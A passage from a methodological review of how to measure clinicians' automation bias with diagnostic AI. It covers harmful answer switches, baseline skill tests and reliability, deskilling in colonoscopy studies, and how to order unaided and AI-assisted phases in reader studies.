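| Where the tumour began | 48 of 56 | 45 | 3 | 9 |
| All tasks | 93 of 120 | 81 | 12 | 34 |

On the benign-or-malignant task, pathologists matched the wrong prediction three times out of four without making a single harmful switch.

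In 36 of the 81 observations, the AI's suggestion must have been the same as the pathologist's unaided diagnosis, because the first three tasks offered only two answers and so only one way to be wrong. The other 45 come from the last task, in which the pathologists chose among five organs. A pathologist who chose breast unaided and colon after the AI wrongly suggested colon would be among the 45, even though the AI may well have changed the diagnosis. The published tables do not show how often this happened, so the assisted diagnosis differed from the unaided one in at least 12 of the 93 matches and at most 57.

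The 12 harmful switches can also look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. They are 0.2% of all observations, 10% of those with wrong advice, and 35% of the 34 wrong-advice observations in which the pathologist had been right unaided. Guo and colleagues report the first two figures. The first mostly reflects how rarely the model was wrong, so it is no guide to what pathologists would do with a less accurate one. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, harmful switches after wrong advice made up 2.3% of all decisions, ten times the rate in the pathology trial, because the AI was wrong much more often. When it was wrong, the physicians gave up 17 of 48 correct answers, which is also 35%.

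The 35% is imprecise because it rests on 34 answers to at most 15 cases, and some of the 12 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists also switched to a wrong answer with AI in 20 of the 4,347 observations in which both the unaided pathologist and the model were right. That rate is low, but most of those cases were easier, and the AI was supporting the right answer. Only a second unaided reading would show how often pathologists change their minds about the hard cases without any advice.

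### What a reader's correct answers have in common

Dividing by initially correct answers makes the comparison between readers fairer, but a weak reader's correct answers still come disproportionately from easy cases. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice on 50 easy and 50 hard cases, and every reader abandons 10% of their correct answers on the easy cases and 50% on the hard ones. A strong reader who initially gets 50 easy and 40 hard cases right will lose 25 of 90 correct answers, or 28%. A weak reader who initially gets 50 easy and 10 hard cases right will lose 10 of 60, or 17%. The weak reader looks less biased, although both are equally likely to abandon a correct answer on any case they both had right.

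Lucky guesses have the opposite effect. Suppose each case has two possible answers and readers guess at random when they don't know the diagnosis. A reader who knows 80 of 100 diagnoses will guess about 10 of the other 20 correctly, for a total of 90. A reader who knows only 20 will guess about 40 of the other 80 correctly, for a total of 60. If both keep every answer they know and give up half of their correct guesses, the strong reader loses 5 of 90 correct answers (6%) and the weak reader loses 20 of 60 (33%). The weak reader looks far more biased, even though both give up guesses at the same rate and it is sensible to do so when a usually reliable AI disagrees.

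These two effects will not cancel out, and their size will vary from study to study. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, high-ability participants kept a larger share of their correct answers on complex cases than on simple ones, the reverse of the pattern in the example above. Even on the same case, two equally biased readers can switch answers at different rates because one starts with stronger evidence.

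Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing readers on cases that both got right before seeing the advice, and by asking how confident readers are at that point. A harmful switch from a confident answer is better evidence of automation bias than a switch from a guess. Changes in confidence can also reveal the AI's influence when it makes the same mistake as the reader, because the reader may become more certain without switching answers. Campagner and colleagues use changes in confidence this way in their measure of appropriate reliance.

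Omission errors are harder to capture. When a radiologist must report on a scan before seeing the AI's marks, the search is finished before the marks can affect it. The radiologist is then unlikely to remove a tumour from the report just because the software left it unmarked. In practice, the marks may be there from the start, and a radiologist who relies on them may never look at the right part of the image. No switch can be recorded in that case, because the radiologist gave no answer before seeing the marks.

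Raees and Papangelis note that researchers cannot record a change of mind when participants see the advice from the start. To detect omissions in such a study, researchers need to compare aided with unaided performance, as Skitka did. A crossover trial allows this comparison for each reader, but if a reader finds a tumour in one session and misses it in the other, ordinary inconsistency may contribute to the difference as well as the AI.

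A study of automation bias should therefore report harmful switches per initially correct answer as its main measure of commission errors. It should also report the share of initially wrong answers that readers corrected after good advice. For both measures, it should publish each reader's counts and specific diagnoses, so that others can see whether a reader who was wrong twice gave the same wrong answer both times.

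### Does reliance measure the right thing?

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that all such measures can miss what clinicians use AI for. Clinicians may follow part of a recommendation and reject the rest, which a count of accepted and rejected answers cannot represent. In a hospital, the AI may appear as a bedside alert or after the clinician has already placed an order, rather than as a second opinion on a completed diagnosis. Diagnosis may also be only one step towards the clinician's goal, so wrong advice that changes a diagnosis might still help the patient by prompting a test or an early follow-up appointment. Clinicians may also value a tool for something its designers did not intend, such as explaining a decision to a patient or colleague.

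This is a good argument against judging an AI system by reliance alone. A tool that causes a few harmful switches may still be worth having if it saves time or gets patients to a specialist sooner. It is a weaker argument against using reliance measures to study automation bias, where the question is whether people abandon sound judgements because an AI system's output contradicts them. A tool can have all the benefits that Sivaraman and colleagues describe and still have this effect. They also want to keep reliance measures, and they propose more realistic experiments, such as ones in which radiologists write their diagnoses as free text.

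Researchers could also ask readers what they would do next. A dermatologist who changes "melanoma" to "seborrhoeic keratosis" but still orders a biopsy has made a much less dangerous switch than one who sends the patient home. Researchers would need to ask both before and after showing the AI's advice, because some dermatologists would have sent the patient home anyway.

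## Measuring skill before the AI is introduced

Researchers can count harmful switches without knowing how skilled each reader is, but they need a measure of skill to find out whether weak readers over-rely on AI more than strong ones do. They can use a stand-in, such as years of practice or job title, or test each reader on the task without AI.

A stand-in for skill requires only one question on a form, and it does not depend on luck with a particular set of cases. A test takes up readers' time, and luck always affects its scores, but it measures skill at the task in question rather than something that may or may not correlate with that skill.

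### How well experience tracks skill

Experience is sometimes a good proxy for skill. In the eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues, unaided accuracy on the three images for which the advice was wrong rose from 35% among medical students to 56% among physicians with 11 or more years of experience.

In colonoscopy, job title is a much weaker guide to skill. An endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well endoscopists search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* gives the rates of four experienced endoscopists at one centre as 19.0%, 21.4%, 40.7% and 45.7%. Trainees there had a rate of 27.2% without AI, higher than two of the four experienced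 endoscopists.

Experience is no better as a measure of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 Polish endoscopists with 8 to 39 years of experience and found no clear relationship between detection and years since medical school. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, compared six endoscopists in Norway who had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies with seven who had performed between 100 and 1,000. Before any of them used AI, the experienced group found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients and the less experienced group in 31.9%, even though the less experienced group saw more patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists found such polyps less often.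 Pedersen and colleagues suggest that newer doctors may search more carefully or may overestimate the size of what they find.

Rates varied much more within each group than between the two groups. Among the six experienced endoscopists, they ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. Some of that range reflects differences between their patients, but a researcher who had recorded only that they were "experienced" would have treated all six as equally skilled.

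### Studies that compare readers by experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with a fictitious AI product, shows the steepest relationship between experience and errors under wrong advice. The experiment included 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced radiologists, according to the press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023).

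| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study included no unaided readings, so at least two explanations fit the last column. Perhaps the inexperienced radiologists would have classified 36% of the wrong-advice mammograms correctly by themselves, and the very experienced 83%. Both groups would then have given up about 45% of their correct answers, and the difference between them would come entirely from skill. Or perhaps both groups would have scored 80% alone. The inexperienced radiologists would then have given up 75% of their correct answers and the very experienced 43%, and the difference would come from how they treated the advice. The truth is probably somewhere in between,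 but we can't tell where from the published figures.

Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a bias score for mammograms on which the suggested category was too high. The score fell from 4.0 to 2.4 to 1.2 as experience rose. It has the same limitation, because it comes only from assisted readings.

Rosbach and colleagues measured unaided skill. When working alone, their pathology experts misjudged the percentage of tumour cells by about 14 percentage points on average. The researchers then modelled how much each expert relied on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Greater confidence in the unaided estimates was also associated with slightly lower reliance.

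The model did not include each expert's accuracy without the AI, so it can't show whether the more experienced experts relied on the AI less because they were better at the task or for some other reason, such as habit or pride. Like the weight of advice, the scale also doesn't take into account how accurate the AI's estimate was, so lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean less over-reliance.

Another problem with the scale is that inconsistent experts will look reliant. It divides the distance between an expert's two estimates by that distance plus the distance from the second estimate to the AI's. If a pathologist ignores the AI's estimate of 20% and answers 40% the first time and 50% two weeks later, the pathologist has moved away from the AI but still gets a reliance score of 0.25. If less experienced experts are less consistent, this could account for part of the effect of experience.

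Studies also commonly use completed training as a stand-in for measured skill. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to judge from children's records whether each child had autism. In two of each clinician's four cases, an AI system highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time. However, the published percentages imply that this comparison rests on only ten decisions. The trained clinicians also did slightly worse when the AI was right (56%) than when it was wrong, which suggests how much chance and the choice of cases can affect results in such a small sample.

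Using a stand-in for measured skill can also hide a real relationship. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found no correlation between 61 dermatologists' self-reported expertise and how much they gained when the AI explained its predictions. Skill may make no difference to that gain, or dermatologists may be poor judges of their own skill. Testing their skill directly would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

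### When a test is too hard to measure resistance

The largest of these experiments collected answers given without the AI, but they were of limited use because the task was so hard. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 12 photographs of skin conditions to each of 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, who typed their diagnoses. The AI was wrong on an average of about 2.5 of the 12. Its wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and students followed the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise helps doctors resist the AI's mistakes. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, describes expertise as a firewall.

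Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If the wrong-advice photographs were about as hard as the rest, the physicians would have averaged only 0.3 correct answers each on them without AI. Wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy, even if they had accepted all of it, so their stable scores are weak evidence that they resisted the AI.

Xu and colleagues also compared participants they called deferential, whose final answers were correct only on cases where the AI was right, with everyone else. The deferential participants had done worse before seeing the AI's advice. Zewe describes this result in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, saying that the most deferential users performed worst without AI.

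This definition labels many people as deferential when they merely lack skill. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI will miss both of two cases with wrong advice 78% of the time, and so will usually be labeled deferential. The problem is milder in a separate experiment that Xu and colleagues ran with 623 members of the public, who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each participant saw two images with wrong advice. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 60% of the time would miss both images 16% of the time, compared with 4% for someone who was right 80% of the time.

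Deferential members of the public averaged 65.8% before seeing the AI's advice, and the others averaged 72.5%. Some of that gap would exist even if nobody had deferred. The two images that decided the label also counted toward the initial score, so people who got them wrong by chance would tend to have a lower baseline and be labeled deferential. Although the experiment measured skill beforehand, its definition of deference still depended partly on skill. Counting harmful switches, from a correct answer to an incorrect one, would have avoided much of this problem in the public's experiment, where people began with many correct answers, but it could not have solved the problem in the physicians' experiment.

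### What an unaided test needs

A baseline test should use the same task as the assisted phase, including the answer format. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, members of the public were right 69.7% of the time without AI and physicians 11.5%. The public chose between two answers, while the physicians had to name a disease unprompted, so the two scores can't be used to compare their knowledge of dermatology. A multiple-choice baseline would also poorly predict how well physicians do when they write a diagnosis in their own words.

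The baseline cases should also be as difficult as those the reader will later see with AI, particularly those on which the AI will be wrong. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists working alone were right on 83.2% of all cases but on only 28% of those the model got wrong. Anyone who used the overall figure to predict unaided performance on those cases would have expected about 100 correct answers out of 120, but there were only 34. The 66 additional errors would then have appeared to be caused by the AI.

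Experimenters who plant the AI's errors can avoid this by choosing at random which cases get wrong advice. If the errors come from a working system, experimenters can ask a separate group of readers to attempt all the cases unaided, then build a baseline set with a similar range of difficulty. Either way, the baseline set should not be so hard that most readers fail or so easy that most get everything right, because both extremes hide differences in skill between readers.

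Readers should not learn the correct answers during the test. They would learn from the feedback, so their skill would change while it was being measured. They would also find out how accurate they are, which could change how readily they defer to the AI, and the next phase is meant to measure that deference. For example, a reader who finds out that he missed ten of 30 cases has a new reason to defer.

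Working conditions also affect the baseline. When Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts ten seconds per image, the average unaided error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. If readers were under time pressure only in the assisted phase, the AI would therefore look less helpful than it was. Readers also need practice with the software before the test. In the mammography experiment, radiologists read faster as the session went on, and that early adjustment should not count as part of their baseline.

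### How many cases are enough

A test score is partly skill and partly luck, and the luck shrinks as the number of cases grows. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between readers:

reliability = true variance / total variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Total variance is the true variance between readers plus the error variance, which comes from chance. If readers are right with average probability *p* on *n* cases, the error variance is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

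Suppose readers' true accuracies average 75%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The true variance is 0.08², or 0.0064. On a test of 30 cases, the error variance is 0.75 × 0.25 / 30, or 0.00625. Reliability is therefore 0.0064 / 0.01265, or about 0.51, so nearly half of the variation in scores is due to chance. On 120 cases, the error variance falls to 0.00156 and reliability rises to about 0.80.

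A reader whose true accuracy is 75% will usually score between 60% and 90% on a test of 30 cases, and between 67% and 83% on one of 120. The shorter test could easily place an average reader among the best or the worst in the study.

Reliability also depends on how much the readers really differ in skill. The table shows reliability when the true spread is only 4 points, as it might be among specialists with similar training.

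| Cases in the test | Reliability if the true spread is 8 points | Reliability if the true spread is 4 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 120 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 240 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

If participants' skill levels are spread half as widely, researchers need four times as many cases to measure skill with the same reliability. A test that easily separates students from consultants may therefore be nearly useless for ranking the consultants, who differ less from one another.

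Xu and colleagues used twelve cases, which they acknowledge may be too few to analyse individual patterns. Leroy and colleagues had only two unaided cases per clinician, which can barely distinguish a clinician who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. The first would get both cases right 56% of the time, and the second 36% of the time.

Short tests are much better for comparing groups than individual readers, because luck tends to average out across readers. With 50 readers in each group and 30 cases per reader, the standard error of each group's average is only about 1.6 percentage points in the 8-point example. A study can therefore show convincingly that consultants outperform students, even if its results are a poor guide to which consultants are good. Whether 30 cases are enough depends on whether the researchers want to compare groups or individuals.

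Researchers don't know the true spread in advance, but they can estimate reliability from the readers' answers. One way is to divide the cases at random into two halves, score each reader on both halves and calculate the correlation *r* between the two scores across readers. The reliability of the whole test is then about 2*r*/(1 + *r*). In the 30-case example, the two halves would correlate at about 0.34, which gives 0.51 again. The estimate is imprecise when there are few readers.

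The simple formula for error variance assumes that cases are drawn independently for each reader. If all readers see the same cases, reliability will usually be somewhat higher than the table suggests, because a hard set lowers everyone's score and affects their ranking less. Giving each reader a different random set loses this advantage.

### How long a baseline stays valid

A baseline measured before readers start using AI can become misleading, because their unaided skill may then change. They may learn from the AI's suggestions, or they may lose the habit of searching for themselves, which researchers call deskilling.

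The best-known evidence of deskilling is the Polish colonoscopy study. In late 2021, four centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

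If the endoscopists had lost skill, a baseline from the autumn would have overstated what they could do alone by the following spring. But the study did not assign the two periods at random, and it had no comparison group of endoscopists who continued without AI. The patients differed between the periods, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of them. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), said this extra work could have caused the drop.

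Other results from the same study also suggest caution. In the second period, the detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before the AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall, although lost skill could also have lowered the assisted rate. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. Sánchez concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

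Whatever caused the drop, the measured effect of AI depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided colonoscopies from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy.

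In the Norwegian study, by contrast, the 13 endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Pedersen and colleagues recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
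| All (13) | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, neither group's unaided rate differed clearly between the first phase and the last, but this doesn't rule out a change. The experienced group's confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one, to a rise of about two.

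Cause and effect are hard to establish in this study too. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced endoscopists' last phase came on average 17 months after their first. They might have improved over that time anyway, which could have hidden some deskilling. Their patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase, too few to say much about those three individually.

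The two studies may not conflict. When researchers measured unaided performance, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. The measures also differed. The Norwegian one excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in Poland the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Both results would fit a loss of skill confined to detecting small growths, but neither team tested this directly.

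In an experiment that lasts an afternoon, readers are unlikely to gain or lose much skill from using AI, though they may get tired or learn from the cases. If the assisted phase lasts for weeks or months, researchers should repeat the unaided test afterwards with new cases of similar difficulty, and give both tests to a comparison group that works without AI in between. They should also ask readers how much they already use AI at work. If a radiologist has used AI every day for two years, an unaided test measures how well she works without it now, which may differ from how well she worked before she had it.

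## Ordering the unaided and AI-assisted phases

Investigators must decide when readers work without AI and when they work with it. The order matters because an unaided phase, besides measuring skill, gives readers practice and tires them. Readers may also remember the cases later or become attached to their earlier answers.

### Two answers to the same case

In the quickest design, a reader answers a case alone, sees the AI's advice and answers again, as the physicians did in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. This is the most direct way to find cases where a reader switches from a right answer to a wrong one, because the same reader gives both answers within minutes. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) compared the answers of 185 medical students before and after they saw the AI's advice.

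*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that inexperienced residents' accuracy in diagnosing children's fractures rose from 87.5% to 90.1% with AI. The residents corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and gave up a right one in 1.5%. A comparison of separate groups, one with AI and one without, could have shown only the net gain of 2.6 percentage points, not the individual changes behind it.

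The main weakness is that readers sometimes change their minds when they look at a case again, with or without advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents classified mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and then reassessed them with AI. They changed the classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, mostly upwards. None of them reassessed the mammograms without AI, so the extra confidence might also have come from rereading the images, anchoring to the first assessment or learning during the study.

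Investigators can estimate how often readers would change their answers anyway by asking for a second look without advice on some cases. Suppose readers give up 30% of their correct answers after wrong advice and 8% after a second look with no advice. The wrong advice then accounts for about 22 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of cases are equally hard, so investigators should choose at random which of the cases intended for wrong advice will get none. With only a few no-advice cases per reader, investigators can correct a group's average but not an individual's score.

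Readers may also put less effort into a first answer if they know that AI help will follow. This would make the baseline too low and the AI look more useful than it is. One precaution is to make the first answer final on a few cases, without telling readers in advance which ones.

This design works best for tools that clinicians consult for a second opinion. It is a poor model of software that shows its marks on the scan from the start, and it misses the omission errors that such marks can cause.

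### How answering first can change reliance

A reader who writes "melanoma" before seeing the AI's suggestion may feel committed to that answer and keep it when the AI disagrees, whether or not it is right. But answering first also requires the reader to examine the lesion, which provides more evidence for judging the suggestion. Commitment should make readers reject more advice, right or wrong, while better evidence should mainly help them reject wrong advice. Either effect could cause a study in which everyone answers first to understate over-reliance in a hospital where clinicians see the AI's suggestion immediately.

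Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. The 43 physicians in the AI-second group first answered without the AI, using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw the AI's analysis before giving any answer.

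The AI-second group scored 75% on their first answers, which Everett and colleagues used as the baseline for both groups. Final scores were 82% in the AI-second group and 85% in the AI-first group. The adjusted difference was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group led by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient.

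The AI-second group may have scored lower because its physicians had already committed to their own answers. The AI alone scored 87% on average, so physicians who kept their own answers would often have lost marks. But the two groups also received different advice. The AI had instructions to disregard the answers that AI-second physicians pasted in, but it did not always do so. In a random sample of 58 cases, its output contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases. The AI-second group may therefore have scored lower because its advice was less independent and could not correct mistakes that it repeated. To isolate the effect of order, investigators should prepare the advice beforehand and show everyone the same version.

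The trial also can't show whether answering first protects readers from bad advice, because Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice. In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of those changes might have happened without the AI, but no group reviewed its answers a second time without it.

### The Solomon four-group design

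Researchers who suspect that a test changes the people who take it can use a Solomon four-group design. They divide participants into those who receive the intervention and those who don't, then test only half of each group beforehand. Here, the intervention is AI advice and the earlier test is an unaided answer to the same case.

The figures below are invented. They show the share of final answers that are correct, separately for cases the AI gets wrong and cases it gets right. Readers without AI see the same cases without advice.

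| Group | Correct where the AI is wrong | Correct where the AI is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI from the start | 45% | 85% |
| Answer alone, then AI | 55% | 80% |
| No AI, one answer | 60% | 70% |
| No AI, answer then second look | 62% | 71% |

Wrong advice lowers accuracy by 15 points (from 60% to 45%) among readers who did not answer first, but by only 7 points (from 62% to 55%) among those who did. Answering first therefore reduced the harm by 8 points, and a study that required this of every reader would have reported less than half of the harm that occurs in ordinary use.

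The last column shows that right advice raised accuracy by 15 points among readers who did not answer first and by 9 points among those who did. Readers who answered first moved less in response to both right and wrong advice, which suggests that they were committed to their initial answers. If they had resisted wrong advice but still gained 15 points from right advice, more careful thought would be the better explanation.

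Everett and colleagues included the two groups with AI and used the AI-second group's first answers in place of a group that answered once without it. They did not include a group that took a second look without AI. A separate group that answered only once, without AI, would also have been useful, because its members would have known they had only one chance. If they scored higher than the AI-second physicians did on their first answers, the AI-second physicians had probably not been making their full effort.

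The drawback is that this design needs many readers. With four equal groups, the estimate of how much answering first changes the AI's effect has twice the standard error of a comparison between everyone with AI and everyone without. Investigators therefore need four times as many readers for the same precision. They could reduce that number by assigning cases, rather than readers, to the four conditions, so that each reader experiences all of them. But a reader who has to answer first on some cases may start to do so privately on the rest.

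The same design can help in a trial of training to reduce automation bias. A baseline test for bias must include cases in which the AI gives wrong advice, and readers who notice these mistakes may become warier even without the training. Investigators can test only half of the trained group and half of the untrained group beforehand to find out whether the test itself made readers more careful or made the training more effective.

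### A separate block of unaided cases

Readers can instead complete one set of cases alone and a different set with AI. They then have no earlier answer to defend on the assisted cases, and can't recognize a case from the earlier block. The measure of unaided skill also doesn't share its chance errors with the assisted scores, which limits problems from regression to the mean. However, investigators can't identify individual harmful switches, because no reader answers the same case both with and without AI.

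The two sets need to be equally difficult, so investigators should assign cases to them at random, separately for each reader or small group of readers. They must also decide which block comes first. Suppose AI adds 5 percentage points to accuracy, and readers score 4 points higher in whichever block comes second because they have got used to the task. Readers who start unaided will appear to gain 9 points from AI, and readers who start with AI will appear to gain 1. If half the readers take each order, the average gain is the correct 5 points. This also balances out fatigue, which lowers scores in the second block.

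Counterbalancing the order does not cancel out what readers learn from the AI. If using AI first adds another 3 points to later unaided scores, readers who take that order will appear to lose 2 points with AI, and the average gain across both orders will fall to 3.5 points. This effect, called carry-over, is a reason to start with the unaided block if the AI is likely to teach readers something.

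The best order depends on the study's purpose. To estimate the average effect of AI in a short session, investigators should usually have half of the readers start unaided and the other half start with AI. To find out whether weak readers over-rely on AI more than strong ones, they should have everyone complete the unaided block first. A baseline taken after the AI phase could reflect how much each reader had learned from the AI. Practice in the unaided block will raise most readers' assisted scores by a similar amount, so it will hardly affect their ranking.

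Fatigue limits how well a separate block can measure skill. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took more than ten minutes per case, so a baseline of 120 cases would take over 20 hours. Studies that use long written cases can therefore compare groups of physicians but can seldom rank individuals. A block of photographs or short multiple-choice questions is much more practical for ranking.

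### The same cases, weeks apart

In a crossover study, each reader sees every case twice, once with AI and once without, with an interval called a washout between sessions so that memories of the cases fade. Half the pathologists in the PulmoFoundation trial began with AI, but all the experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues began without it. If the experts' estimates changed for some other reason during the two weeks between sessions, that change would be mixed with the effect of AI.

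A crossover study can detect omission errors because readers see the AI's output from the start of the assisted reading, as they would with many products. Every reader reads the same cases with and without the AI, so differences in reader skill and case difficulty do not distort the comparison.

The washout protects against memory, but readers may still diagnose the same case differently in the two sessions. Suppose a pathologist has a 60% chance of diagnosing a particular hard case correctly each time. If the pathologist gets it right in the unaided session, there is still a 40% chance of getting it wrong in the AI-assisted session, even if the AI has no influence. A researcher who counted each such change as a harmful switch would report a lot of automation bias when there was none. A third session, also unaided, would show how often readers change their diagnoses without AI, but few pathologists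 will want to read all 658 cases three times.

Memory distorts results most when the AI session comes first, since readers may recall the AI's suggestion along with the case. Investigators can check for this by comparing unaided answers on cases where the AI gave wrong advice. If readers who have already seen that advice give the same wrong answers more often than readers who haven't, they probably remembered them from the AI session. A longer washout reduces this risk but leaves more time for readers' skills to change, particularly if they use AI at work in between.

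Regulators encounter these studies when companies apply to sell diagnostic software. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives recommendations for testing software that helps detect disease in radiology images and includes an appendix on sources of bias in reader studies. The recommendations are not binding, and companies may take another approach that meets the legal requirements. The American College of Radiology describes a 2026 petition to exempt some of these products from premarket review. According to the petition, FDA commonly recommends studies with multiple readers and multiple cases to show that a product improves performance, although the regulations do not explicitly require them.

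The FDA rejected the arguments for an exemption. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency had put on hold every application it later cleared under one product code over several years, each time partly because the performance testing was deficient.

For such an application, the order of the phases should match how clinicians will use the product. If radiologists will finish their own search before switching the software on, it is realistic to collect an unaided answer and then an assisted one. If the software's marks will be visible from the start, a crossover study is a better match. But higher average accuracy with a product may still reveal little about automation bias, because a good product rarely gives wrong advice and the average includes all the cases on which it was right.

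### Separate groups of readers

In a parallel-group study, investigators randomly assign readers to work with or without AI, as in the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviews. Readers never see a case twice, which avoids memory and carry-over effects, and nobody has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Both groups go through the same session, so practice and fatigue affect them alike.

A parallel-group study needs many more readers than a study in which each reader works both with and without AI, because one group may happen to contain better diagnosticians. If readers' true accuracies average 75% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and each reader answers 30 cases in every condition they take part in, the parallel-group study needs about four times as many readers for the same precision. This assumes that AI helps or harms every reader to the same extent. If the effect varies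 between readers, the advantage of using the same readers is smaller.

Parallel groups can show the average harm that wrong advice causes, but not which readers it harmed. To relate harm to skill, investigators would have to measure every reader's baseline on a separate block of unaided cases before one group starts using AI. The no-AI group would then show how well readers with a given baseline score do on the later cases without advice.

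### When every group receives advice

A parallel-group study can have a control group and still lack an unaided measure. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, both groups of 22 physicians were offered ChatGPT-4o recommendations for six cases. The control group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other group's had errors planted in three cases. The physicians had 75 minutes for all six cases and could choose whether to consult the AI.

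Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Qazi and colleagues conclude that the erroneous recommendations worsened performance by inducing automation bias.

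The trial shows convincingly that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice. It does not show that they did worse than they would have done alone, because the gap between the groups has two parts:

score with right advice − score with wrong advice = (score with right advice − unaided score) + (unaided score − score with wrong advice)

The first part is the benefit physicians lost when the advice stopped being right, and the second is the harm the wrong advice caused. Only three of the six cases differed between the groups, so if the errors had no effect on the other three, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. If the physicians' unaided scores on those cases would have been halfway between the two groups' scores, the wrong advice lowered their scores by 14 points. If they would have done no better alone than with the flawed advice, it didn't lower their scores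 at all.

Physicians were also free to ignore the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the difference between the groups understates the effect on those who consulted it. Physicians who were unsure of a diagnosis may have been the most likely to consult it, which would again make skill hard to separate from reliance.

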